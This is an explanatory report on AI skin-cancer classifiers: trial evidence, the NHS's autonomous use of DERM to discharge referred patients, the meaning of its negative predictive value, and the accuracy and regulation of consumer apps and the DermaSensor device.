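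Only randomized trials that follow patients can measure a classifier's effect on biopsies and missed cancers, and there are few. Ivanovic and colleagues found three randomized studies of AI in dermatology published up to March 2025: the Korean trial, a trial of personalized acne treatment, and a study of people at high risk of melanoma, in which surveillance was not cost-effective over two years.

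Pham and colleagues describe what appears to be the same surveillance trial, with 315 adults. One group had three-dimensional photographs of the whole body, repeated dermoscopy and a remote dermatologist's review every six months. They had more biopsies and excisions than patients with usual care, and their care cost more, but doctors found a similar number of cancers in both groups. The trial is weak evidence about a classifier's advice because it tested the whole package, in which junior clinicians examined the patients and specialists reviewed the images. It does show that doctors who inspect patients more closely can do more surgery without finding more cancer. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports a similar pattern from a Dutch trial presented in 2026, which gave a phone app to patients rather than to doctors.

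Pham and colleagues recommend that studies of AI report the number of lesions removed per cancer, missed or delayed cancers, and the thickness of the tumours found. They cite a randomized trial of another imaging method, reflectance confocal microscopy, which uses a laser to show individual skin cells without a biopsy. Adding it to the examination of suspect lesions raised the share of removed lesions that were malignant from 18.9% to 33.3%, so doctors removed about three lesions per cancer instead of five. The Korean trial of classifier advice measured only diagnoses, so it can't show whether the trainees' better answers led to fewer biopsies or fewer missed cancers.

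## DERM in the English health service: discharge without a dermatologist

In the trials of classifiers on patients, a doctor examined everyone, whatever score the software gave. Hospitals in England have begun to drop that step for some patients. They use DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a classifier from the London company Skin Analytics, to sort people whose family doctors suspect skin cancer. If DERM classifies a lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the photograph. The most important figure for this autonomous use is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of "benign" results that are correct.

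### From referral to discharge

The National Health Service (NHS) aims to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days of an urgent referral. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the official guidance on DERM, describes a pathway with these steps:

1. A family doctor examines the lesion and, if it could be cancer, refers the patient to hospital as an urgent case.
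2. The hospital books some patients straight into a face-to-face appointment, for example those with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer.
3. The others go to a photography clinic, where a healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer takes pictures with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens.
4. DERM assigns the lesion to one of seven classes: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intra-epidermal carcinoma (a very early squamous cell cancer), actinic keratosis, atypical nevus or benign.
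5. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result, with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes.
6. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

When a lesion has features of more than one class, DERM reports the most serious class, whereas the phone classifier in the Australian and Austrian trials reported the most probable one. DERM's rule should lead to fewer missed melanomas but more false alarms.

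DERM can't assess some lesions, including those on the palms, soles, nails and mucous membranes, and those under hair. A doctor at one hospital described the effect on referrals in a comment on NICE's draft guidance, published in the *Diagnostics Consultation Document*. The hospital books 10% to 15% of urgent referrals straight into a face-to-face appointment. Of the patients it photographs, about 24% have a lesion that DERM excludes, and 1% are affected by a technical fault, usually with the wifi. DERM therefore assesses about two-thirds of all urgent referrals there, and a dermatologist reviews the excluded photographs remotely.

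### The Class III mark and NICE's conditions

DERM has a Class III CE mark. A CE mark certifies that a device meets European safety and performance requirements for the use its maker has declared, and Class III is for the highest-risk devices. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, DERM is authorized to make clinical decisions without a doctor's oversight, and an independent body keeps reviewing the company's safety reports. NICE did not assess Moleanalyzer Pro, the classifier in several of the contests with dermatologists, because its declared use is to help a doctor decide on a biopsy, not to sort referrals.

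The mark doesn't certify that DERM saves dermatologists time or is worth its price of £30 per referral. NICE judges those questions for the health service, and in 2024 its advisory committee drafted guidance that would have limited DERM to research. Skin Analytics and NHS England, the body that runs the service, objected. A panel then ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which calls for weighing the likely benefits against the risks while data collection continues. The committee had already accepted that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist and could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists. The panel decided that this was enough for conditional use under the framework.

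The final guidance of May 2025 allows hospitals to use DERM for three years and pay for it from core funds, under several conditions:

- The patients must be adults on the urgent pathway, in a hospital with a teledermatology service (one in which dermatologists assess photographs remotely).
- A healthcare professional must review the result for every patient with black or brown skin.
- Hospitals must monitor DERM's performance regularly.
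- Skin Analytics must collect the evidence that NICE has asked for and confirm every year that the work is on track.

Under NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), the company must fill two gaps in the evidence before NICE can recommend DERM for routine use. The company has to show how DERM affects the service, including waiting times, biopsies, face-to-face appointments and costs, and how accurate DERM is on skin types V and VI. NICE also wants records of each patient's age, sex, ethnicity and skin type, and of cases in which DERM and the doctors disagreed. It suggests comparing hospitals that use DERM with similar ones that don't, or the same hospital before and after it adopts DERM.

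NICE used to class a third evidence gap, how DERM's accuracy compares with that of teledermatology, as essential too. In March 2026 it downgraded this gap to supporting evidence and asked for separate data on DERM with and without a doctor's review. It also renumbered the guidance from HTE24 to HTG746, leaving the recommendations unchanged. NICE rates the existing evidence on the comparison as good but indirect. Because of the downgrade, it could approve DERM permanently without a new study of whether DERM or a remote dermatologist misses more cancers.

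### Moving to autonomous use

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to obtain each patient's informed consent and to consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician checks the cases that DERM would discharge. Once a hospital is confident in how it uses the software, it "can move to autonomous use". For patients with black or brown skin, the second read should continue for the whole three years.

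Skin Analytics dates this wording to December 2025, when NHS England also published a toolkit for hospitals, and describes it as a recommendation to use DERM autonomously, though it only permits this. The company also quotes the government's ten-year health plan, under which AI triage is expected to be standard in dermatology by 2028–29, subject to NICE's approval. NICE's three-year period ends in May 2028, so the plan assumes a favourable decision.

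Some hospitals stopped second reads of benign results before the guidance appeared. A doctor in rural East Anglia told NICE that their hospital did so in September 2024, eight months before publication.

The largest expansion began in autumn 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that all 18 NHS trusts (hospital organizations) in the South East of England are adopting DERM for three years, extending it to another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts in England already used it. The company's modelling suggests that the region could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early and free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 appointments. Elsewhere, the same announcement puts the share of early discharges at up to 40%. The two percentages may have different denominators, since DERM can't assess every referral.

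The rollout could produce the before-and-after evidence that NICE wants, but only if trusts record their appointments, biopsies and waiting times before they switch DERM on. Skin Analytics tells hospitals that the company alone is responsible for generating evidence and that hospitals need not take part, but NHS England says trusts should collect data with the company.

### What an NPV of 99.5% means

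Stanciuc reports that, in the company's monitoring, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The second figure, the negative predictive value (NPV), is less impressive than it sounds because most referred patients don't have cancer.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have skin cancer, a hospital that discharged all 1,000 unseen would be right about 900 of them, an NPV of 90%. That cancer rate is close to the company's own experience of more than 25,000 cancers in more than 250,000 patients. DERM's NPV of 99.5% should therefore be judged against a baseline of about 90%.

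If DERM finds 98 of the 100 cancers, it misses 2. For those 2 to be 0.5% of the patients it clears, it must clear 2 / 0.005 = 400 patients.

| | Patients discharged | Cancers among them | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Discharge 400 at random | 400 | 40 | 90% |
| Discharge the 400 that DERM clears | 400 | 2 | 99.5% |
| The same, if 3 more cancers never came to light | 400 | 5 | 98.8% |

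In this example, DERM misses 2 cancers, whereas discharging the same number of patients at random would miss 40. It clears 398 of the 900 patients without cancer, a specificity of 44%, which the headline figures leave out. Dermatologists still have to review the 600 patients it does not discharge, of whom 98 have cancer.

Cancer may also be more common among referred patients than this example assumes. One consultee estimated that at least 20% of urgent referrals have skin cancer, including basal cell carcinoma. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, DERM would miss 4 cancers and correctly clear about 354 patients, and the NPV would drop to 98.9%.

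Even with a very high NPV, DERM would miss a noticeable number of cancers at this scale. If each of the 27,000 appointments in the South East represents one discharged patient, and 0.5% of those patients have cancer, that is about 135 missed cancers a year. Dermatologists would have missed some of these as well.

### The evidence from hospitals

NICE relied mainly on three published studies and the company's data. Thomas and colleagues (2023) measured DERM's performance at two NHS trusts. Marsden and colleagues compared DERM with face-to-face dermatologists in one study (2023) and with a teledermatology service in another (2024).

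| | DERM's sensitivity | Doctors' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Doctors' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, 2023 | 96–100% | – | 70.1–73.4% | – |
| Marsden and colleagues, 2023 (face to face) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| Marsden and colleagues, 2024 (remote) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

DERM's sensitivity was similar to the doctors' in both comparisons, but the estimates are imprecise. In the 2024 study, the confidence intervals were 84.7% to 98.1% for DERM and 88.7% to 99.5% for the remote dermatologists. Neither study tested for equivalence. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is weaker than finding that it was equally sensitive.

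One consultee, who disclosed being a co-author of the 2024 study, replied that DERM and the dermatologists had each missed one of its seven melanomas. The consultee also argued that a study large enough to prove equal sensitivity might be unaffordable and would delay a useful technology. The point about size is fair, because cancer is rare among referrals. But seven melanomas are too few to show whether DERM is as good as a dermatologist at finding melanoma, the skin cancer that kills most often.

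DERM's specificity varies much more, from 45% to 73%, and this determines how much work it saves. In the example above, a specificity of 73% would mean about 660 discharges per 1,000 patients instead of 400. The lower end looks more realistic, since the company's recent monitoring implies 44% and its economic model assumed 42%, based on real-world data.

The company gave NICE monitoring data on 85,955 lesions from April 2020 to November 2023. Only 27,747 of them had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. According to the company's comments to NICE, DERM caught 3,608 of 3,708 cancers (97%) and 631 of 664 melanomas (95%). It missed 5.0% of melanomas and 2.2% of the other cancers, so the figure for all skin cancers overstates its sensitivity to melanoma, the most dangerous one.

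### Is DERM safer than a dermatologist?

Supporters often cite a white paper that Edge Health wrote for NHS England in 2024. According to Stanciuc, its main comparison found that dermatologists who saw patients face to face were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma, while DERM was right 99.8% of the time. At those rates, there would be 11 melanomas in every 1,000 patients the dermatologists discharged, compared with 2 in every 1,000 for DERM.

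Here too, discharging everyone would give an NPV of over 97%, because only about 2.7% of the dermatologists' patients and 2.5% of DERM's had melanoma. The dermatologists' NPV of 98.9% is surprisingly low. If they cleared 80% of the benign lesions, they missed about a third of the melanomas. Yet in its own comments to NICE, Skin Analytics cited a Cochrane review that put the sensitivity of dermatologists using a dermatoscope at 92%. At that sensitivity, their NPV would be about 99.7%, almost the same as DERM's.

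DERM's advantage therefore depends on which studies represent the dermatologists. DERM would look much better against the dermatologists in the German ADAE study, but their 73.4% sensitivity reflected written diagnoses, not decisions about whom to discharge. Only a direct comparison on the same patients would establish whether DERM has an advantage, and NICE no longer treats that evidence as essential.

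### What the second read catches

Unity Insights and the University of Surrey evaluated DERM at several hospitals for the government and reported the results in their comments to NICE. Of the patients DERM would have discharged, second readers sent 36% (754 cases) to the hospital for further review. Seven of these cases turned out to be cancer, and the hospitals' dermatologists discharged 41% of them after review. In the Thomas study, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges.

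If the 754 cases were the 36%, DERM had marked about 2,100 patients for discharge, and the known error rate was 7 in 2,100, or 0.3%. This independent result is close to the company's figure.

It also allows a rough estimate of the cost of the second read. Skin Analytics estimates that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by dropping it. At the company's price of £17 per second read, that would pay for about 3,500 reads. At the evaluators' rate, those reads would catch about 12 cancers, using £5,000 and 75 appointments for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the cancers are slow-growing basal cell carcinomas or melanomas, and the evaluators' comments don't give the types.

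The British Association of Dermatologists told NICE that hospitals needed substantially more evidence before they removed the second read, including evidence on the cost of missed diagnoses. Another consultee wrote that a clinician should stay involved until there was enough data for DERM to work alone, "and that will take years". NICE replied that its guidance included safeguards, namely professional review where necessary, monitoring, and national oversight.

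### Waiting lists

The main argument for autonomous use is that England doesn't have enough dermatologists. NICE cites a 2021 count of 659 consultants, with 159 full-time vacancies and at least ten trusts that had no consultant dermatologist. In July 2024, 441,000 patients were waiting for non-urgent dermatology appointments. Remote review of photographs is quicker than seeing patients, but NHS England pointed out in the consultation that it still takes a dermatologist's time.

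Delay also harms patients with cancer. Skin Analytics says that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are found among patients on non-urgent lists, where the wait can be up to a year. NHS England put the share of cancers on these lists at up to 48%. Confirming that moles are harmless leaves dermatologists less time to find these cancers.

Dropping the second read would free an estimated 900 appointments and lead to about 12 more missed cancers. On a simple count, this is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 75 of the patients given the freed appointments has a cancer that would otherwise have waited. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and a missed cancer may go undiagnosed for longer than one on a waiting list.

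DERM may also free fewer appointments than it seems to. It recognizes only a few kinds of benign lesion and doesn't diagnose inflammatory conditions such as psoriasis. NICE's clinical experts worried that patients with these conditions would just move from the urgent queue to the non-urgent one, when a dermatologist could have diagnosed and treated them in a single visit. A hospital professional who uses DERM commented to NICE that many of the lesions it clears should never have been urgent referrals, so training family doctors might cost less.

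Hospitals also disagree about whether DERM reduces biopsies. One trust reported 10% fewer biopsies after adding DERM to an established teledermatology service. The professional who doubted the value of DERM thought biopsies had probably increased, because it is hard to tell patients they need no treatment after the software has labelled their lesion high-risk.

### Finding the cancers that DERM missed

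A missed cancer is not immediately apparent. The patient goes home, the lesion grows, and months or years later a doctor diagnoses it, perhaps at a different hospital. The discharge letter tells patients to return if the lesion changes, but this works only if they notice the change and don't trust the first result too much.

The comments to NICE include two hospitals' own counts of missed cancers. The hospital in East Anglia knew of four in almost 9,000 cases: an early melanoma, two squamous cell carcinomas and a basal cell carcinoma. The other had assessed more than 12,000 patients since April 2022 and knew of six, including three early melanomas. It judged 37% of its cases suitable for discharge without a clinician's review, or about 4,400 patients, so the known error rate was about 0.14%. The company's monitoring suggests a rate of 0.5%. The hospital may do better than average, or some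 of its missed cancers may not have been found yet.

The same hospital listed 18 missed or delayed cancers over eight months in its pathways without AI. Doctors make mistakes too, but the 18 can't be compared with the six, because the doctor who supplied the figure called it anecdotal and didn't say how many patients those pathways had handled.

Autonomous use makes this monitoring harder because the hospital learns of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back, whereas a clinician's second read can reveal one within days. The evaluators looked for patients who returned within six months, which is too short to catch many slow-growing cancers. DERM's measured sensitivity could therefore rise after a hospital drops the second read, simply because fewer of its errors are found.

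Hospitals could avoid this in two practical ways. They could link discharged patients to the national cancer registry, which NICE lists as a possible source of data, and count the cancers that appear later. They could also keep the second read for a random sample. Reading 5% of 27,000 discharges would take 1,350 reads and cost about £23,000 at the company's price. The sample would contain about 7 missed cancers if the NPV were 99.5% and about 14 if it had fallen to 99%. Counts this small would still give some warning of a decline.

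Such a warning matters because DERM's performance can change. DERM doesn't learn from new cases by itself, but the company periodically releases new versions, and a hospital may change its cameras or staff. NICE requires the company to report significant changes and new safety concerns.

### Lesions and patients that DERM serves less well

The exclusion of palms, soles and nails is sensible, given PanDerm's trouble with cancers on the hands and feet. But Black and Asian people are more likely to have lesions in these places, so they are less likely to receive a quick answer from DERM. The dermatologists' association asked NICE to count the cost of an equitable service for the excluded patients, who make up as many as 25% of those referred. NICE's published reply only thanked the association for its comment.

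The requirement for a second read on black or brown skin has the same effect, but for a better reason. By the time of the consultation, DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on skin types V and VI and caught all 27 cancers. With so few cancers, its true sensitivity could be as low as 87%. Skin Analytics says its system automatically sends these patients to a clinician when DERM would have discharged them, and that they make up about 2% to 4% of the total. The precaution therefore adds few reviews, and it seems justified given that other classifiers have done much worse on darker skin, whether because of their training images or the mix of diseases.

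NICE's clinical experts wanted hospitals to measure skin colour with an instrument instead of the Fitzpatrick scale. The company and several consultees replied that few clinics have such instruments. The evidence plan accepts the Fitzpatrick scale, so the scale's weaknesses will affect the data NICE uses to make its decision.

### The maker's data and responsibility for mistakes

Much of the evidence for DERM comes from the company that sells it, and NICE has made the same company responsible for collecting the rest. As an outside check, Unity Insights and the University of Surrey examined 5,878 lesions at four sites and confirmed the performance figures in the company's quarterly reports. NHS England has also promised an independent group to oversee the data.

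The company also gains biopsy results from the arrangement. Hospitals that share them pay £35.90 per referral, including the dermatologist's remote review, instead of £38.20. The professional who doubted DERM's value asked whether the NHS had undersold its pathology reports to a private firm that could use them to improve its product. NICE again replied only that it had considered the comment.

Responsibility for a wrong discharge is less clear than responsibility for data. A dermatologist who sends a patient home with a melanoma is responsible for that decision, but when DERM is used autonomously, responsibility is spread over several parties. NHS England told NICE that each trust decides whether to adopt DERM and signs off the clinical risk within a national framework. Skin Analytics is responsible for ensuring that the device performs as its certificate requires. The person who takes the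 photograph has to apply the exclusions, and the professional quoted above warned that a healthcare assistant may not recognize an ulcerated lesion as unsuitable. In that case, the patient could receive the wrong result even if the classifier worked as its maker intended.

NICE reminds health professionals that its guidance doesn't override their responsibility for decisions about individual patients. When DERM discharges a patient, no professional has made that decision, and the guidance has no rule on who is liable.

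Hospitals must ask patients for their consent. NHS England reported that 99.95% agreed at one trust that was using DERM autonomously. In interviews, patients liked the speed of the service, but some said a clinician's review was important for them to accept it. The committee's lay members preferred a face-to-face examination. Consent also requires that patients understand what they are agreeing to, but the same sceptical professional found that many arrived at the clinic without fully understanding the pathway, even after receiving the leaflets, and that staff needed extra time to explain it.

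## Phone apps and handheld devices for patients and family doctors

DERM assesses photographs that hospital staff take after a family doctor has referred the patient. In 2017 Esteva and colleagues hoped to reach people much earlier. They cited a forecast of 6.3 billion smartphone subscriptions by 2021 and wrote that phones running such networks could provide "low-cost universal access to vital diagnostic care". Anyone with a phone can now photograph a mole and get an opinion from software, but it is often unreliable.

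The makers of these apps are a mixed group. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) searched the Apple and Google stores for the most popular apps that diagnose skin lesions. One of the apps they tested, Rash Detector, comes from a Canadian company called I Lov Guitars Inc. They also tested ChatGPT, since people can show a mole to a general chatbot. Newer chatbots still make dangerous mistakes: in Lynch's test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both mistook an invasive melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth and said the patient could go home.

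### Ten apps from the stores

In December 2026 a Northwestern University team led by Murad Alam published a test of skin cancer apps in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The team identified 16 eligible apps but tested only ten, because the other six were no longer in app stores by April 2026. Each app assessed two photographs from each of 193 patients, of whom 110 had a benign lesion and 83 had a precancerous or cancerous one, including 20 with melanoma.

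The ranges below come from *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), a news report in the Russian science magazine N + 1.

| | Worst app | Best app |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers and precancers | 42.2% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, melanoma only | 0% | 100% |

Two apps in the table reached a sensitivity of 90%, but they did so by flagging nearly every lesion. Another app reached a specificity of 80%, and none reached both.

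An app can reach high sensitivity by flagging most lesions. One that flagged 90% of photographs at random would flag about 90% of the cancers and clear about 10% of the benign lesions. For any app that flags photographs at random, sensitivity and specificity add up to about 100%. Two apps flagged all 20 melanomas, but each had a specificity of at most 15%, for a total of at most 115%.

Another app missed all 20 melanomas. The sample is small, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because an app that detected 17% of melanomas would miss 20 in a row only about one time in 40.

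The test used photographs taken in a clinic, not by patients at home. Clinic staff usually take sharper and better-lit pictures than patients do, so the apps may do worse at home. However, benign lesions seen in a clinic are probably harder to judge than the moles people photograph at home, which may have lowered the apps' scores in the test.

### SkinVision and the choice of lesions

SkinVision, a Dutch app, has much more evidence behind it. It uses a CNN to rate a lesion as low, medium or high risk, and a team of remote dermatologists supports the service. Dutch insurers have paid for it since 2019. According to MDedge, it was available to 2.2 million insured people by 2021, and about 1% of them used it.

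Sangers and colleagues tested the SkinVision app on 785 lesions in 372 patients in 2020 and published the results in *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App*. The app's sensitivity for cancers and precancers was 86.9% and its specificity was 70.4%. SkinVision funded the study with an unrestricted grant but had no part in its design or analysis.

Sensitivity was 91.0% on iPhones and 83.0% on Android phones, so the Android version missed almost twice as many cancers and precancers per 100. This difference between phones is a form of dataset shift that users can't see.

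The specificity of 70.4% combines two groups of benign lesions. The app cleared 80.1% of those the researchers had included as controls, but only 45.5% of those that had looked suspicious. With fewer controls, the study would have reported a lower specificity for the same app. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, a trial described below, cites four studies that checked the app against biopsies. Their sensitivities ranged from 57% to 87% and their specificities from 27% to 83%, so the sensitivity that Sangers and colleagues reported is at the top of the range.

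SkinVision now claims a sensitivity of over 90% and a specificity of 89%. It also reports that 80% of patients who used the service through Dutch primary care in early 2026 received a low-risk result. With the claimed accuracy, the app would rate 20% of lesions as risky only if about one in nine were cancer. If the share were 3%, which is more likely for spots that people choose themselves, the specificity would have to be about 82%.

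Even with a specificity of 89%, an app can raise many false alarms when a person checks several moles. If the app's errors on different moles are unrelated, it would clear all the moles of only 31% of people with ten harmless ones (0.89¹⁰), and the other 69% would get at least one false alarm. At a specificity of 80.1%, the figure for the control lesions, 89% would get at least one.

### What happened when 19,009 people could use it

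Accuracy studies can't show what people do with an app's answer, and most don't involve the app's users. The review *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* found nine small studies published by April 2019, in which clinicians rather than the apps' users had chosen and photographed the lesions.

The SPOT trial measured the effects of giving the SkinVision app to ordinary people. Marlies Wakkee's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam invited about 226,000 adults covered by one Dutch health insurer, and just over 19,000 agreed. The researchers gave a randomly chosen three-fifths of them free access to the app for a year and told the others to see their family doctor about any lesion that worried them. The insurer and SkinVision funded the trial.

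| After 12 months | Offered the app | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Insurance claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 |

The increases in benign claims and costs were statistically significant, but the differences in cancer and melanoma were not. For every 1,000 people offered the app, about 13 more made a claim for a harmless lesion, and the insurer paid about €16,000 more. The best estimate is that 4 more cancers were found per 1,000 people, but the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 8. If the best estimate is right, the insurer paid about €4,000 more for each extra cancer found.

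Two features of the trial make the app's benefit harder to detect. The researchers counted everyone they had offered the app, including people who may never have opened it. The people who took part were also unusual, since doctors diagnosed a skin cancer or precancer in 6.7% of them in the same year, compared with 2.4% of those who did not respond to the invitation. Wakkee suggested to MDedge that taking part had prompted people in the control group to have their skin checked. An app might do more for people who pay less attention to their skin, but they are also less likely to install it.

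An earlier comparison by the same group shows why randomization mattered. It matched 18,960 SkinVision users with 56,880 people who hadn't used the app. Dermatology Times reports that 5.9% of the users and 1.7% of the others made claims for benign growths, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. In the randomized trial the gap was 1.3 points. The trial's gap was probably smaller partly because some participants never used the app, but some of the difference must arise because people who choose to download it differ from those who don't. As Wakkee put it, some of the users are "just very worried about their skin".

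### A device that doesn't take photographs

Family doctors in the United States have a different tool. In January 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that measures how light scatters in the skin. It has no connection to the Stanford network's method apart from the use of machine learning and the purpose. The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*, describes how it works:

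1. The doctor picks a lesion that already looks suspicious and touches it with the tip of the device.
2. A lamp sends white light into the skin through an optical fibre, and a second fibre collects the light that scatters back.
3. A spectrometer measures the intensity of the returning light at different wavelengths, and the algorithm uses 47 of them, between 360 and 810 nanometres.
4. The screen shows "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". In the second case it adds a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles that of a cancer.

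In the main trial, 1,005 patients at 22 primary care sites had 1,579 lesions biopsied. The device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%. Its manufacturer, DermaSensor, reports that there were 224 cancers and that the family doctors' own sensitivity was 83.0%. The counts below are calculated from these figures.

| Result | Cancers | Benign lesions | Share that were cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
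| "Investigate Further" | 214 | 1,075 | 17% |
| "Monitor" | 10 | 280 | 3.4% |
| All lesions | 224 | 1,355 | 14% |

An "Investigate Further" result barely changes the estimated chance of cancer, raising it from 14% to 17%. A "Monitor" result is more informative, but the device gives it for fewer than one lesion in five, and about one in 29 of those lesions is cancer. The FDA accepted a similar specificity in earlier tests because it judged that finding more cancers outweighed the extra referrals.

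The low specificity partly reflects the threshold. Dermatology Times (2025) cites a sensitivity of 86.4% and a specificity of 67.2% at an "optimized" threshold, close to SkinVision's results in the study by Sangers and colleagues. Specificity also depends on which lesions are tested. DermaSensor (2026) says the device clears 21% to 33% of the benign lesions that doctors had biopsied, but 61% to 77% of those that had worried patients.

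The company also says that the device reduces the number of cancers that family doctors fail to refer by 30% to 52%. These percentages match two of the reader studies in the FDA's decision, in which doctors' sensitivity rose with the device from 82.0% to 91.4% and from 80.5% to 86.3%, so the share of missed cancers fell by 52% and 30%. For the AUC, though, the studies showed only that doctors did not get worse with the device. Some of the gain may therefore have come from referring more patients, which doctors could do without the device.

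The FDA limits DermaSensor to lesions that a doctor already finds suspicious, so it can't help with a cancer the doctor doesn't suspect. It is for patients aged 40 and over, and the FDA forbids its use for screening or as the only basis for a decision. Of the 700 patients in its training data with a recorded Fitzpatrick skin type, only 11 had type V or VI, the two darkest. The FDA tells doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when they refer patients of types IV to VI with pigmented lesions. The FDA also ordered further testing after the launch, in groups that represent the US population, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*.

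### How American and European law classify these products

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by the controls they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as proper labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, and class III devices need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Any new type of device starts in class III. A manufacturer can move its product out of that class through the 510(k) route, by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such product exists and the risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can ask for a De Novo decision, which creates a new category. DermaSensor took the De Novo route, so later devices can claim equivalence to it.

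Two older devices for dermatologists had received premarket approval. MelaFind, approved in 2011, photographed lesions at several wavelengths, and Nevisense, approved in 2017, measures electrical resistance in the skin. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that the maker withdrew MelaFind because its specificity was only 10%. Nevisense is still on sale, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34% for melanoma.

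In March 2026 the FDA moved this kind of device from class III to class II, so new ones can use the faster 510(k) route. Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) sets out the order and the dispute behind it. Most of the FDA's outside advisers had said in 2022 that they needed more evidence from real-world use before the agency could write adequate controls. The FDA disagreed, mainly because a dermatologist uses these devices as an addition to an examination. It did tighten the controls in response:

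- Sensitivity must exceed 90% for cancers that are likely to spread, unless the maker can justify another figure.
- Clinical tests must cover the relevant ages, body sites and skin types.
- The label must describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm.
- The maker must monitor performance after launch, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

Meeting a minimum sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a device is useful, since two of the Northwestern apps met the same minimum by flagging nearly everything. The advisers had asked the FDA to also consider false alarms.

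The order covers devices for doctors trained in skin cancer, and DermaSensor's category covers devices for other doctors. An app that tells a member of the public whether a mole is dangerous fits neither, so its maker would legally need premarket approval or a new De Novo request. The advisers also thought software used without a doctor should meet a higher standard. AJMC's *Concerns About AI-Based Dermatologic Mobile Apps* (2024) reports that no dermatology app had FDA approval as of March 2024.

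Apps reach the public anyway because the law depends heavily on what a maker says its product is for. A maker who calls an app educational, or adds that it doesn't give a diagnosis, can argue that it is not a medical device, although people will use it to decide whether to see a doctor. The FDA would have to challenge such apps one by one, and its targets could change quickly, as the disappearance of six apps before the Northwestern test suggests.

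Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* explains that the European Union used to treat these apps as class 1 devices, like plasters and reading glasses. Makers generally certify class 1 devices themselves, so an app could carry a CE mark without any outside body checking its accuracy. SkinVision was in this class when the SPOT trial began, according to Onderzoek met mensen, the Dutch register of medical research.

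The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, which requires review by an independent body. Older class I apps can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers applied for that review by May 2024. SkinVision now has a class IIa mark, two classes below DERM's class III. Górecki, Tatka and Brusey (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, note that the EU's AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk. This applies to devices that need an independent review, so an app whose maker denies that it is a medical device can avoid both laws.

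### False reassurance and false alarm without a doctor nearby

Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not work on the Northwestern study, told ABC News (*Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use*, 2026) that the apps "can give you false reassurance or make you overly anxious". Which effect does more harm depends on what the person would have done without the app.

The table assumes that 1,000 people each photograph one worrying spot, that 30 of the spots are cancers, and that the app performs as SkinVision did for Sangers and colleagues. It also assumes that everyone who gets a high-risk result sees a doctor, and that half of those who get a low-risk result stay at home. The second assumption is based on a pilot study by Wakkee's group, in which half of 50 patients who wanted to see their family doctor said they would stay at home after a low-risk result.

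| | People who had planned to see a doctor | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 cancers | 2 diagnosed later | 26 diagnosed sooner |
| The 970 harmless spots | 341 visits avoided | 287 extra visits |

The app saves visits in the first group but delays two diagnoses, while in the second group it finds cancers but creates many unnecessary visits. The SPOT results look more like those of the second group, with more visits for harmless lesions and perhaps a few more cancers found.

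The benefit in the second column also depends on a doctor who can examine and remove the lesion. Where the nearest one is hours away or unaffordable, the 26 people with cancer may get an accurate warning but no treatment. The 287 false alarms are also worse there. A local dermatologist can rule out cancer with a short examination, but people without one nearby have to pay for a journey or live with the worry. If many of them travel, everyone waits longer, including patients whose cancers nobody has flagged.

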